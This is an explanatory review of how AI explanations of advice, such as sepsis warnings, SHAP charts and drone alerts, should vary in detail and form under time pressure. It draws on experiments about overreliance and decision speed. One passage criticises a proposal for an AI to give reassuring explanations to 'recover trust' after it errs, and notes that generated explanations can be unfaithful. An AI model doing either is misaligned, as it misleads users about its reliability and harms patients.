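# Matching the detail and form of AI explanations to users in urgent and safety-critical decisions

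## What an explanation of AI advice can contain and how it is judged

A decision-support system is software that advises a person who still makes the decision. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Gambetti, Han and colleagues, 2025) traces medical systems back to rule-based programs of the late 1950s. Many current systems instead learn from patient records and combine dozens of inputs in ways that nobody can interpret directly. Developers therefore attach explanations, which range from a single percentage to a page of reasoning.

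Designers of AI advice systems have to decide how much to include in an explanation and what form it should take. They can use the same explanation style for everyone or vary it with the reader, the task and the time available. Most of the evidence on which approach works better comes from medicine.

### One warning in five forms

Suppose a hospital's software processes the latest measurements from a 67-year-old woman two days after bowel surgery and flags her for sepsis, an out-of-control immune response to infection that can damage organs. Bhargava, López-Espina and colleagues note in *FDA-Authorized AI/ML Tool for Sepsis Prediction* that early treatment, particularly with antibiotics, can improve outcomes, and that sepsis is hard to recognise early because it looks different from one patient to the next.

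The shortest message on the doctor's screen is a bare warning, "possible sepsis". Adding a probability makes it "possible sepsis, 68%". The doctor can then distinguish this patient from one at 35%, provided she knows what the number means, which can be unclear. Sepsis ImmunoScore, a real tool that Bhargava and colleagues developed and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised in April 2024, produces a score from 0 to 100 and one of four risk categories. The "high" category runs from 30.6 to 87.2, so patients with very different scores get the same label. The FDA's summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *Sepsis ImmunoScore*, warns users not to read a score of 20 as a 20% chance of sepsis, even though Bhargava and colleagues describe calibrating the scores to the probability of sepsis.

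A SHAP chart gives each input, such as a blood value, a bar whose length and direction show how much it raised or lowered the predicted risk.

A text explanation gives reasons in ordinary or professional language. Here it might read: "Raised lactate, fast breathing and low blood pressure together suggest that her organs are getting too little blood. Her normal white cell count lowers the risk slightly but does not rule out infection."

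Similar-case retrieval shows the doctor past patients who resemble the current one and what happened to them. It might show, for example, that 13 of the 20 closest matches developed sepsis. The value of these matches depends heavily on which measurements the developers chose to compare patients. If the current patient recently had surgery, a past patient with the same lactate level but no recent surgery may be a poor guide.

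A saliency map colours the parts of an image that most influenced the software's output. The patient's blood values would not yield one, but if the software also analysed her chest X-ray, the map might highlight a patch at the base of the right lung. The doctor would then know which area influenced the output, but would have to work out for herself what is there.

### How a SHAP chart adds up

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations. It is now the standard choice for explaining predictions from tables of patient data: of the 15 studies that Gambetti and colleagues group under explanations added after training, 12 used it. The chart starts from a baseline, usually the model's average prediction over its training patients. If that baseline is 20%, the invented patient's chart could read like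 this:

| Input | Her value | Effect on predicted risk |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | | 20% |
| Lactate | 3.8 mmol/L | +18 points |
| Respiratory rate | 26 per minute | +14 points |
| Systolic blood pressure | 94 mmHg | +12 points |
| Temperature | 38.4 °C | +8 points |
| White cell count | 7.2 × 10⁹/L | −4 points |
| Prediction | | 68% |

In symbols, the prediction $f(x)$ is the baseline $\phi_0$ plus the contributions $\phi_i$ of the $M$ inputs:

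$$f(x) = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{M} \phi_i$$

SHAP calculates the contributions as if the model received its inputs one at a time. For example, a smaller model with only two inputs, lactate and respiratory rate, might predict a 20% risk given neither, 35% given only lactate, 30% given only the respiratory rate, and 55% given both. If lactate comes first, it adds 15 percentage points and the respiratory rate then adds 20. If the respiratory rate comes first, it adds 10 and lactate then adds 25. SHAP averages the two orders, which gives lactate 20 points and the respiratory rate 15. These add to the initial 20% to make 55%. Together the two inputs raise the predicted risk by 10 points more than the sum of their separate effects, and the averaging splits that surplus evenly between them.

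With more inputs, the same average covers every possible order. The ImmunoScore has 22 inputs, which can be ordered in about 10²¹ ways, so its software estimates the values from 100 rounds of random simulation.

Lundberg and Lee proved that only one way of dividing a prediction among its inputs meets three conditions. The contributions must add up to the prediction, a missing input must get zero, and an input's share must not shrink when the model comes to depend on it more. This does not guarantee that the chart is the only valid explanation. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the proof leaves open how to calculate a prediction when some inputs are "unknown". A missing lactate value could be replaced with the average over all patients, or with the value typical of patients with similarly low blood pressure. The two choices can produce different bars for the same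 patient and model.

The bars also do not describe the disease. *Explainable Retrospective Sepsis Classification Based on Elixhauser Comorbidity Groups* warns against reading SHAP values as causes, since they describe only how a model's output moves relative to its baseline. For example, the ImmunoScore's sample screen lists a slightly raised white cell count of 11.5 among the inputs that *lower* the risk. A doctor who learned to treat a raised count as a sign of infection could easily take this for a mistake, though it may accurately describe what the model did.

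### Level of detail and modality

Level of detail is how much information an explanation contains, from a bare recommendation to full reasoning. Modality is the form that carries the information, such as text, speech, a chart or a marked image. A nurse who reads all five bars of the chart aloud changes the modality but keeps the detail. If a designer cuts the chart to its three longest bars, the modality stays the same but some detail is lost, because those bars bring the total to only 64% and leave the last four percentage points unexplained.

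An explanation can leave out detail and still be correct. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes an experiment that varied soundness, whether an explanation is correct, separately from completeness, whether it covers all the underlying causes. The three-bar chart is sound but incomplete. The two-sentence text is harder to classify because "her organs are getting too little blood" is not in the SHAP values. The person or language model that wrote the text added that medical claim, which might be wrong even when the prediction is right.

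Existing classifications separate the content of an explanation from its form. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) codes each explanation's content on one scale and its format (textual, visual or hybrid) on another. *Display Content, Display Methods and Evaluation Methods of the HCI* (2025) reports a scheme with separate headings for detail matched to the user's expertise and for presentation. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) adds interactive formats, which let users choose the level of detail by opening further layers or changing an input to see what happens.

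Experiments are often less careful. Gambetti and colleagues describe a vignette study by Hur and colleagues (2025), in which participants decided on written or pictured cases instead of real patients in their care. The 63 clinicians saw predictions of how much blood a surgical patient would need, first as a result only, then with a SHAP chart, then with the chart and a written clinical explanation. The last version scored highest on trust, satisfaction and acceptance. But it added both information and a second format, so a hospital cannot tell from the comparison which of the two helped. To separate them, researchers would have to present the same content as a chart and as text, each in a short and a long version.

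Even that design has limits because, as *Explaining by Removing* (2020) observes, some formats convey richer information than others. A picture can show the exact outline of a patch on an X-ray at a glance, while describing it in prose would take a paragraph. The same problem affects tailored explanations, in which a designer or the software chooses the detail, content or modality for a particular user or situation. If emergency staff do better with a short chart than with a long text, either the length or the format could be the reason, so it remains unclear what to change for other users.

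### When delay is costly and when error is costly

The difference between urgent and high-stakes decisions matters for explanations, though people often use the two terms interchangeably. A decision is urgent when delay makes the outcome worse. For example, a dispatcher rerouting delivery vans around a closed road loses money every minute, but a poor route only makes parcels late. Planning radiotherapy is safety-critical because a wrong dose can injure the patient, even though the team may have days to check it. The dispatcher has a reason to want a shorter explanation, while the radiotherapy team has time for a long one if it helps them catch mistakes.

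Sepsis decisions are both urgent and safety-critical. Every hour of delay in detecting sepsis significantly lowers the chance of survival, according to HealthDay's *FDA Approves AI Sepsis Tool That Detects Infection Hours Earlier Than Doctors* (2026), a news report on a newer tool from Johns Hopkins University. When the FDA (2024) authorised the ImmunoScore, it warned of unnecessary treatment for patients whose risk the software overestimates, delayed treatment for those whose risk it underestimates, and overreliance that could lead to "ineffective patient management".

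In sepsis, though, the time available is measured in hours. The ImmunoScore waits up to three and a half hours for missing test results. Half a minute spent on a chart is a small part of that time for one patient, but a larger burden for a doctor with many patients waiting.

### What studies measure

Overreliance means following the system's advice when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. Suppose two doctors use the same software to judge the same ten patients. One sees only a warning or an all-clear, while the other also sees a text explanation. Crosses mark errors.

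| Patient | Sepsis? | Software's advice | Doctor with bare advice | Doctor with text explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | treat | treats | treats |
| 2 | yes | treat | treats | treats |
| 3 | yes | treat | waits ✗ | treats |
| 4 | yes | treat | treats | treats |
| 5 | no | wait | waits | waits |
| 6 | no | wait | treats ✗ | waits |
| 7 | no | wait | waits | waits |
| 8 | yes | wait ✗ | treats | waits ✗ |
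| 9 | no | treat ✗ | waits | treats ✗ |
| 10 | yes | wait ✗ | waits ✗ | waits ✗ |

Both doctors decide seven of the ten cases correctly. The first is right in five of the seven cases where the software's advice is right and in two of the three where it is wrong. The second always follows the advice, so she is right in all seven cases where it is right and in none of the three where it is wrong.

Within these ten patients, the difference does no extra harm, because each doctor misses two cases of sepsis and treats one patient who does not have it. The difference affects their overall accuracy when the software's quality changes. If $p$ is the share of cases in which the advice is right, $a$ the doctor's accuracy in those cases and $b$ her accuracy in the rest, her overall accuracy is $pa + (1-p)b$. Suppose both doctors keep the same habits. If the software is moved to a hospital where it is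 right only half the time, the first doctor still gets about 69% of cases right, while the second drops to 50%. If it improves until it is right 90% of the time, the second doctor gets 90% right and the first 71%. An average from one experiment is therefore specific to the share of wrong advice the researchers included.

How often people follow advice is no better as a measure. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of a system that is right two-thirds of the time and users who follow it two-thirds of the time. The users' accuracy can be anywhere from 33.3% to 100%, depending on which advice they follow.

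More detailed explanations may improve people's overall accuracy while making them less likely to reject wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged used-car prices with AI advice that was right 75% of the time. Their accuracy was 61.8% when they saw only the overall verdict and 66.9% when they also saw separate verdicts from the photographs and the specifications, with written reasons. But they rejected wrong advice less often with the added detail, 35.4% of the time instead of 43.8%, although the differences across all four versions of the display were within the range of chance. If both changes are real, the more detailed display prevented about seven wrong rejections per hundred decisions and caused two more wrong acceptances. That is a good trade for car prices, but a bad one wherever following wrong advice does more than about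 three and a half times as much harm as rejecting right advice, as may well be the case in safety-critical decisions.

*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that some studies report only whether person and system together beat the person alone. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments chosen because they measured appropriate reliance in some form. Thirteen reported overreliance, 8 reported underreliance, and 20 recruited novices. Most asked participants to decide before seeing the advice and again afterwards, which helps distinguish reliance from agreement. A doctor who had already ruled out sepsis and then reads "no sepsis" has agreed with the software without relying on it. However, deciding first also gives participants a pause for independent thought that an emergency may not allow.

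The remaining measures are decision time, workload and trust. Decision time is the interval between seeing the case and deciding. Workload is the effort the task demands. Researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire such as the NASA-TLX, a rating scale that *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019) found was used in explanation studies. Trust is an attitude towards the system, which Raees and Papangelis distinguish from reliance, a behaviour. For example, a doctor can distrust a tool but still follow it because nothing else is available.

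Preference is which version people say they would rather have, and it is easy to measure. In *Interpretability of an FDA-authorized AI/ML sepsis diagnostic tool improved by SHAP values*, Watson, Staples and colleagues (2026) showed 30 clinicians a sepsis tool's screen with and without SHAP values. All 30 preferred the version with SHAP values, and they interpreted the values correctly in 235 of 240 assessments. The study's primary outcomes were correct interpretation and self-reported understanding, and neither measures whether a clinician would notice a wrong score.

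## Why the right explanation depends on the listener and the time available

The software that flagged the surgical patient for sepsis could tailor its message to each doctor. The theoretical case for doing so starts from ordinary conversation, where speakers leave out most of what they know and count on the listener to fill the gaps. In *Logic and Conversation*, the philosopher Grice (1975) treated talk as a joint activity with a purpose and described maxims that speakers normally follow. Under his two maxims of quantity, a speaker should give as much information as the purpose requires and no more. Grice compared this to mending a car together. If one person needs four screws, the other should hand over four, not two or six.

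How much explanation a warning should include depends on what the user has to decide. A nurse deciding whether to repeat a blood pressure reading needs less explanation than a doctor deciding whether to start antibiotics.

Grice was less sure of the second maxim, which is not to say more than is needed. He conceded that saying too much might merely waste time, but he also thought it could raise side issues and mislead listeners, who may assume that the speaker had some reason for including the extra information. A doctor reading a SHAP chart could make the same assumption. The patient's normal white cell count is on the chart because the software lists every input, but a doctor who thinks somebody picked it out for her attention may give it more weight than its four percentage points deserve. Wasting time is also a more serious fault when a patient is getting worse than it is in a chat.

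### Calculating how much to say

Grice offered no way to calculate how much is enough. The Rational Speech Act model does, and Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021), in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*, present it as a direct formalisation of his idea. It has a rule for listeners and a rule for speakers. A listener who hears a message $u$ works out the probability of each possible meaning $p$:

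$$L(p \mid u) \propto S(u \mid p)\,P(p)$$

Here $P(p)$ is how likely the listener thought $p$ was before hearing anything, and $S(u \mid p)$ is how likely a speaker who meant $p$ would be to choose the words $u$. Scontras and colleagues illustrate the rule with a blue square, a blue circle and a green square, all equally likely at first. The word "blue" fits both the blue square and the circle. But a speaker who meant the circle could have said "circle", which fits only that object, so a listener who hears "blue" gives the blue square a probability of 0.6 and the circle 0.4.

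The speaker weighs how well the listener will understand against the cost $C(u)$ of the message, such as the time it takes:

$$V(u) = \log L(p \mid u) - C(u)$$

The logarithm is zero when the listener is certain of the right meaning, and it falls steeply as the probability the listener gives that meaning drops. In the full model, speakers choose higher-value messages more often but not always. In the example below, the speaker always chooses the highest-value message.

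Das, Demberg and Feit (2026), in *Must AI Spell It Out?*, apply the model to an assistant that speaks alerts to a person watching several drones. Suppose drone 3's battery is running out. The assistant can say "drone 3, battery low" or just "battery low", an underspecified message, which leaves the listener to supply something from what she knows. Suppose also that the short alert could mean only drone 2 or drone 3, and that the assistant would be equally likely to use it for either. The wording then favours neither drone, and the listener falls back on what she expected. An operator whose briefing mentioned drone 3's weak battery gives the right drone a probability of 0.9. One without the briefing gives it 0.5. With invented costs of 0.2 for the short alert and 0.5 for the full one, the values are:

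| Listener | Alert | Probability of right drone | Logarithm | Cost | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Briefed | "battery low" | 0.9 | −0.11 | 0.2 | **−0.31** |
| Briefed | "drone 3, battery low" | 1.0 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.50 |
| Unbriefed | "battery low" | 0.5 | −0.69 | 0.2 | −0.89 |
| Unbriefed | "drone 3, battery low" | 1.0 | 0 | 0.5 | **−0.50** |

The short alert is better for the briefed operator and the full one for the unbriefed operator. The better choice changes at a probability of about 0.74, where the short alert's loss in understanding equals the 0.3 it saves.

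Time pressure moves that point. If time matters three times as much, the time penalties rise to 0.6 and 1.5, and the short alert scores higher for the unbriefed operator too (−1.29 against −1.50), even though she would have to guess which drone it refers to. Whether that is sensible depends on the consequences of a wrong guess, which the formula does not include.

The costs in the table are also arbitrary. *Planning Ahead with RSA* (Das, Duff and colleagues, 2025) derives them from the situation. Its planner compares whole sequences of alerts. A long alert occupies several time steps, during which the operator takes in nothing else, so its cost comes from delaying other information. For each sequence, the planner estimates how the operator's beliefs would change. For example, she might initially give the true value of a battery reading a 10% chance. If an alert draws 80% of her attention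 to that reading, her belief in the true value rises to 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.82. The planner then picks the sequence that gives the most accurate beliefs about critical readings over the whole period. The 2025 evaluation used only simulated listeners. Since then, 114 people have worked with the planner or a conventional assistant, and people generally understood the planner's short alerts.

### What it means for tailoring to reduce ambiguity

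"Battery low" is nearly clear to one operator but could equally mean either of two things to the other, so ambiguity depends on both the message and the listener. Tailoring a message reduces ambiguity if the listener assigns a higher probability to the intended meaning than she would have with the standard message.

The effect of tailoring depends on what the standard message was. If the assistant used to send everyone the short alert, tailoring raises the unbriefed operator's probability from 0.5 to 1. If everyone used to get the full alert, tailoring saves the briefed operator time but makes her message more ambiguous, lowering her probability from 1 to 0.9. When a designer promises that tailoring will make explanations both clearer and quicker, the two benefits may go to different users.

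The assistant also has to identify which kind of user it is addressing. Suppose half the operators had the briefing. Perfect tailoring then has an average value of −0.40, compared with −0.50 for always sending the full alert and −0.60 for always sending the short one. Mistaking a briefed operator for an unbriefed one lowers the value by 0.19, while the opposite mistake lowers it by 0.39. If the assistant misjudges both groups at the same rate, tailoring becomes worse than sending everyone the full alert once that rate passes about a third. Hospital software may record a doctor's job title and specialty, but probably not that she examined the patient ten minutes ago.

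Moving from alerts to explanations of advice raises a more basic difficulty, because the model rewards a message when the listener ends up believing what the speaker meant. In the drone work the assistant always has the true readings, so the listener should believe it. A sepsis prediction can be wrong, and a perfectly clear explanation of it would still get the top score.

For advice of that kind, it makes more sense to judge an explanation by the decisions people make with it. Zhou, Besch and colleagues (2026) did something similar for map directions in *Effective explanations support planning under uncertainty*. They collected 1,200 explanations and scored each by how efficient and reliable the resulting route would be, with a penalty for having to replan. High-scoring explanations helped participants more with navigation than low-scoring ones did.

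### When an explanation is worth the delay

*Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making* (Horvitz and Barry, 2013, first presented in 1995) calculates the value of showing information to NASA engineers monitoring the Space Shuttle's engines. An engineer who noticed a fault during a burn might have to choose quickly between continuing, which could destroy the engine, and stopping, which could leave the Shuttle short of the speed it needed. The value of an extra piece of data is the improvement it brings to the engineer's decision minus the loss from the time spent reading it, so data that would not change the decision has no value.

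One version of the calculation assumes an expert who makes the best decision the displayed data allow. Another models what the particular user would do. To build models of trainees, expert trainers took the full model of the engine and deleted the distinctions that trainees had not yet learned. The best display can therefore differ between a trainee and an expert with the same data and deadline.

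A simplified version, offered only as an illustration, is that reading an explanation pays when

$$(\text{errors prevented} - \text{errors caused}) \times \text{harm per error} > \text{reading time} \times \text{cost of delay}$$

Suppose that over 100 warnings a full explanation prevents six wrong decisions and causes two, because some doctors follow bad advice that comes with good-looking reasons. If each wrong decision does 100 units of harm, the explanation saves four units per warning. It takes half a minute to read. A one-line summary takes five seconds, prevents two wrong decisions and causes one, so it saves one unit per warning. After subtracting the delay, the gains per warning are:

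| Cost of delay per minute | Full explanation | One-line summary | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 units | +3.00 | +0.83 | full explanation |
| 9 units | −0.50 | +0.25 | one-line summary |
| 15 units | −3.50 | −0.25 | no explanation |

The full explanation is best when delay does less than 7.2 units of harm a minute, the summary is best between 7.2 and 12, and the bare warning is best above 12. This figure has to include the harm to everyone who waits, since reading 40 full explanations takes 20 minutes away from other patients.

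If each of the two errors that the full explanation causes is three times as harmful as each of the six it prevents, the explanation does not reduce total harm, and it is not worth reading even when the user has all day to decide.

### Why more detail can help one reader and hinder another

The numbers in this rule depend on how people take in information. Cognitive load theory starts from the limits of working memory, the small amount of information a person can hold in mind and use at once. John Sweller argued in *Cognitive Load During Problem Solving* (1988) that the effort of solving a problem can use up the capacity a student needs to learn from it. This implies that following an advice system's explanation uses some of the capacity a person needs to make the decision.

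Horvitz and Barry cite George Miller's 1956 estimate that people can consider five to nine items at once, and a 1965 study that put the limit at two in distracting surroundings. If those figures apply here, a doctor in a quiet office could take in all five bars of the sepsis chart, while one at a noisy bedside might take in only lactate and respiratory rate.

The theory also applies to the form of an explanation. Sweller and Paul Chandler later found that students learned less when they had to mentally combine a diagram with separate text. By the same reasoning, a label on the suspicious patch of an X-ray should take less mental effort to follow than a paragraph beside the image describing where to look.

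Guidance that helps novices can hinder experts, a pattern Kalyuga, Ayres, Chandler and Sweller described in *The Expertise Reversal Effect* (2003). Novices need the explanation to organise the material because they lack the knowledge to do it themselves. Experts already have that knowledge and spend effort reconciling the guidance with it. Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn't Fit All* adds that extra support can also affect motivation, making novices feel competent but leaving experts feeling less autonomous.

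A junior doctor should therefore benefit from the sentence connecting lactate, breathing and blood pressure to poor blood flow, while an intensive care specialist may do better with just the values. Researchers have studied the effect extensively, and Learning and the Brain describes a recent meta-analysis of 176 effect sizes from 60 studies. But this research is about learning. A student who struggles with an explanation today may understand the subject better next week, whereas the doctor has to act now. Expertise is also specific to a subject. A senior surgeon may know a lot about sepsis but very little about SHAP values, so she could need less explanation of the medicine and more help with the chart.

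People work faster and more accurately when a display matches their task, because otherwise they have to translate the information into the form they need. Iris Vessey proposed this theory, called cognitive fit, in *Cognitive Fit* (1991) to explain conflicting results from experiments on graphs and tables. Graphs show relationships, such as trends and comparisons, and tables show exact values. A doctor who wants to know whether lactate has been rising since surgery should do better with a line graph, but a number is better for checking whether it has passed 4 mmol/L. She may ask both questions within a minute, so a profile that labels her a "visual" user would be a poor basis for choosing the format.

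### The effort of checking

These theories describe how well people can use an explanation, but not whether they will make the effort. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) treats this as a choice between doing the task alone, checking the system's advice, and accepting it without checking. Accepting takes almost no effort, so people check only when the benefit of being right is worth the work.

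This could explain why many earlier experiments found that explanations did not reduce overreliance. In one, participants estimated the calories in a photographed meal, and the explanation listed the calories in each ingredient. Checking the list took about as much work as making the estimate. Vasconcelos and colleagues predicted that explanations would reduce overreliance more when the task was hard and the explanation easy to check, and that larger rewards would also reduce it. Five studies, in which 731 people solved mazes with help from a simulated AI, supported these predictions. The explanation reduced overreliance on harder mazes but made no difference on easy ones.

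On this account, the length of an explanation matters less than the effort of verifying it. "68%" is short, but the doctor can check it only by assessing the patient from scratch. "Lactate 3.8 at 14:10, up from 1.6 this morning" takes longer to read, but she can compare it with the laboratory record in seconds. The form of an explanation can also change the effort. She can look at an outlined patch on an X-ray immediately, but she has to search for one described in writing.

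The account also distinguishes stakes from urgency. High stakes should make people check more because checking is more beneficial, while urgency should make them check less because the time is harder to spare. Sepsis is both high-stakes and urgent, so the theory alone cannot predict what a doctor will do. The maze studies varied difficulty and payment but involved no risk of harm, so they give only limited guidance on how doctors weigh stakes against urgency in a hospital.

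Vasconcelos and colleagues also discuss earlier research on designs that force people to think, for example by making them wait before they see an explanation. These designs reduced overreliance, but people also followed correct advice less often. Participants performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least, which is a reason to be careful with proposals that aim for satisfaction or trust.

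### Proposals for adaptive explanations

Several recent proposals turn these ideas into design rules. *Adaptive XAI in High Stakes Environments* (Fernando, Nakisa and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for emergency teams that would estimate each person's workload, stress and emotion from brain activity, heart signals and eye movements, and use these to estimate trust. It would then adjust the timing, detail, content and form of explanations. It would give short, high-level summaries when workload was high, explain early and calmly when the user was stressed, and simplify the content and offer more guidance when the task was unfamiliar. It would switch to visual or interactive formats if the user's attention drifted.

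The framework is conceptual, and Fernando and colleagues do not report testing these rules. They cite studies in which high workload was associated with lower trust and worse performance. These studies are evidence that workload matters, but they don't show that shorter explanations solve the problem. The rules can also conflict. A junior doctor at her first cardiac arrest would be overloaded, stressed and unfamiliar with the task, so the rules would call for both a shorter explanation and more guidance.

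The rule for poor AI performance is more worrying. Fernando and colleagues recommend responding with corrective, fallback or reassuring explanations to "recover trust", along with indicators of confidence. A correction or an honest statement of low confidence could help the user, but reassurance could do harm, because people should trust a system less while it is making mistakes. A program that adjusts its explanations to keep trust high could easily lead users to trust the system beyond its abilities, a danger that Fernando and colleagues themselves warn about.

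Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026) argue in *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* that a practitioner who sees "kidney function +0.15" beside a suggested change of dose learns something about the algorithm but not why the change makes clinical sense. They propose systems that use language models to give that reason in a form that suits the user's background. They derived ten design principles from theories of explanation, fieldwork with six nursing staff in German home care and interviews with six AI experts, and illustrated the principles with five mock-ups. The nursing staff varied in their qualifications and first languages, so a single wording is unlikely to suit them all. The work is reasonable evidence about what users might need, but they did not test whether the explanations improve decisions.

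Meske and colleagues would also sometimes prioritize explanations that are plausible in context over full algorithmic detail. This could produce a convincing medical explanation that has little to do with how the software reached its answer, and they acknowledge that keeping explanations faithful is a problem.

Other parts of the theory have more support. The maze studies tested the idea that easier checking reduces overreliance. Researchers have also tested the drone planner with people and run experiments with algorithms that select explanations for individual users. None of this work tests the broader rule that people under pressure should get shorter explanations. In the drone study, the planner chose which problems to mention and when, as well as how briefly, so its success can't be attributed to brevity. It also had accurate information about what each person had been told, because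 the experimenters had written the briefings.

### What brevity can remove

The main objection to shortening explanations under pressure is that it may remove what a person needs to catch an error. Suppose the lactate of 3.8 belongs to the patient in the next bed. A chart with lactate as its longest bar may remind the doctor that her own patient's last result was normal, but a message that reads "possible sepsis, 68%" leaves lactate out. She fills the gap with what she already believes, as the Rational Speech Act model describes, so a short message is especially risky when the software's mistake fits her expectations.

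Choosing the details by calculation does not remove this risk, because Horvitz and Barry's method uses the software's own model to decide which data matter. If a sepsis model did not account for the way pain after surgery can speed up breathing, it would assign little value to showing the doctor a note about pain, even though that note might reveal the mistake. Horvitz and Barry recognised that their models could be incomplete and were working on ways for the software to estimate how reliable its own diagnosis was.

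A common-sense solution is to layer the detail, with a short message first and the rest one step away. Horvitz and Barry's Vista system did this for Shuttle data. Each engine system had a compact summary that expanded when the software inferred a problem, and engineers could open any other information themselves. The panels kept their relative positions as they grew, so engineers did not have to search for them. Mission Control began using a second version in 1993. Horvitz and Barry report that experts and trainees were enthusiastic, but they do not compare decisions made with and without the layers.

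For sepsis, the first layer might give the probability and the two largest contributions, with the full chart below it and the trends and similar cases below that. This saves time for a doctor who doesn't need the rest. However, opening a layer is a form of checking and takes effort. If Vasconcelos and colleagues are right, doctors under the most pressure will open the fewest layers, and a doctor who doesn't suspect that the advice is wrong has little reason to open any. So the first layer would have to include possible reasons to doubt the advice, such as a missing test or an old blood result, even if they make the message longer.

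Horvitz and Barry also suggested leaving all the data on the screen and highlighting the most valuable items, with fewer highlights when time is short. A doctor could then still notice a reading that the software didn't highlight, though she would have to find it among clutter that a shorter explanation would leave out.

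## Experiments under time pressure

Someone with ten seconds left to decide may look only at the highlighted readings on a screen, even if it shows all of them. Researchers have simulated such urgent decisions with countdown clocks, fast-moving simulations and advice that is sometimes wrong. Most of these experiments vary something related to explanation length, such as when the advice appears or how much of its reasoning a system displays, and few directly compare a short explanation with a long one.

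### Advice before or after a first answer

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) compared showing people AI advice from the start with showing it only after they had made an initial decision. Online participants solved logic puzzles in which they played doctors treating a queue of sick aliens. Each alien had a list of symptoms and its own treatment rules, which participants often had to chain together. For instance, brain fog might imply low blood pressure, and low blood pressure with migraine, thirst and bloating might call for tranquilizers. Some aliens had two medicines that worked. The one that accounted for more symptoms scored 1, the other 0.5, and a wrong medicine 0.

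The software recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, the second-best 20% and a wrong one 20%, so it would score 0.70 on its own. Its explanation was one line naming the intermediate condition, such as low blood pressure, that led to the recommendation. One group saw the advice and explanation together with the puzzle. A second group had to answer first, then saw the advice and explanation and could change their answer. A third got a random mix of the first format, the second format and no help, and a fourth never got help. Under time pressure, participants also saw a countdown for the session and a suggested limit of 60 seconds per alien. The limit turned red when it ran out, but participants could take longer.

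The first figure in each table cell is for work without timers, and the second is for work with them. Overreliance is how often people gave the software's answer when that answer was not the best one.

| Experiment | Help | Average score | Seconds per alien | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | None | 0.58 → 0.59 | 63 → 41 | |
| First | Before answering | 0.74 → 0.72 | 48 → 39 | 51% → 56% |
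| First | After answering | 0.75 → 0.75 | 65 → 56 | 37% → 42% |
| First | Mixture | 0.70 → 0.65 | 61 → 44 | 59% → 65% |
| Second | None | 0.66 → 0.51 | 86 → 44 | |
| Second | Before answering | 0.77 → 0.74 | 76 → 41 | 41% → 59% |
| Second | After answering | 0.79 → 0.76 | 79 → 55 | 36% → 44% |
| Second | Mixture | 0.73 → 0.73 | 76 → 54 | 50% → 44% |

In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers. This made the two conditions harder to compare, because people who had worked with timers kept up the same pace after the timers were gone. The second experiment is better evidence because each of its 316 participants worked through a single 20-minute session, either with timers or without.

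Without timers, the order made almost no difference in that second experiment. People who had the advice from the start took 76 seconds per alien, only three fewer than people who had to answer first, presumably because they worked through the puzzle anyway. With timers, people who had the advice from the start took 41 seconds, while those who had to answer first took 55 because they still had to solve the puzzle before getting help. At those averages, people could finish 29 aliens in 20 minutes with the advice first and 22 with the advice afterwards, for total scores of roughly 22 and 17. Without timers, the total for 20 minutes would be about 12 with either order. Time pressure made up-front advice the better form of help because it now saved a lot of time and hardly changed the average score.

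Participants saved part of this time by checking less. Overreliance on up-front advice rose from 41% to 59%. The average score doesn't show this, because following good advice quickly also raises the score, and because half of the software's imperfect recommendations were medicines that worked and earned half marks. Accepting one of those in a hurry is sensible. It would be much less sensible with drug doses, where an imperfect recommendation may have no partial value. In the first experiment, the increase in overreliance was smaller, from 51% to 56%, and could be due to chance.

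These experiments are about when to give help. All the advice came with the same kind of one-line explanation, so they can't show whether explaining it mattered. Swaroop and colleagues ask whether recommendations without explanations would have led to similar results. They also found that some people consistently overrelied more than others, which is a reason to consider adapting help to the individual.

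People under time pressure may tend to keep whichever answer came first. Swaroop and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment by Cao, Gomez and Huang in which people answered first and then saw the advice. Giving them less time to reconsider usually made them rely on the advice less, perhaps because keeping an answer is quicker than changing it. The alien puzzles don't fit this pattern perfectly, though, since overreliance rose slightly even among people who had answered first.

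### How long an explanation takes to use

Explanations can speed people up without making them more accurate. In a master's thesis, *Investigating the Temporal Aspects of AI Explanations*, Greinecker (2025) asked 239 people whether the cartoon character Waldo appeared in crowded pictures. Software suggested an answer, and half of the decisions had a time limit. Some participants also saw the software's confidence, mock-up saliency maps, or both.

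The time limit made people less accurate and less confident in their answers, yet they trusted the software more and followed it more often. The maps made decisions faster and increased compliance, but people did not give more correct answers. Compliance increased mainly for correct "Waldo is here" suggestions and mistaken "Waldo isn't here" suggestions. The first kind is easy to check if the map points to the right spot, but checking the second means searching the whole picture, which someone in a hurry wants to avoid. Greinecker warns that a doctor could similarly accept a mistaken suggestion that a patient has no tumour.

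The form of an explanation greatly affects how long people spend on it. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants made a decision, saw an AI suggestion and decided again, with no time limit. Compared with no explanation, the second decision took 1.9 times as long when the display highlighted the inputs by importance, 3.2 times as long when a bar chart showed the importances, and 4.0 times as long when a text described them. The three forms carried much the same content, so this is close to a comparison of form alone. The extra time may have gone into useful thought, but people in an emergency may not have that time.

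People also spent about half as long on the second decision when the AI agreed with their first answer. They therefore give an explanation the least attention when the AI agrees with them, including when both are wrong.

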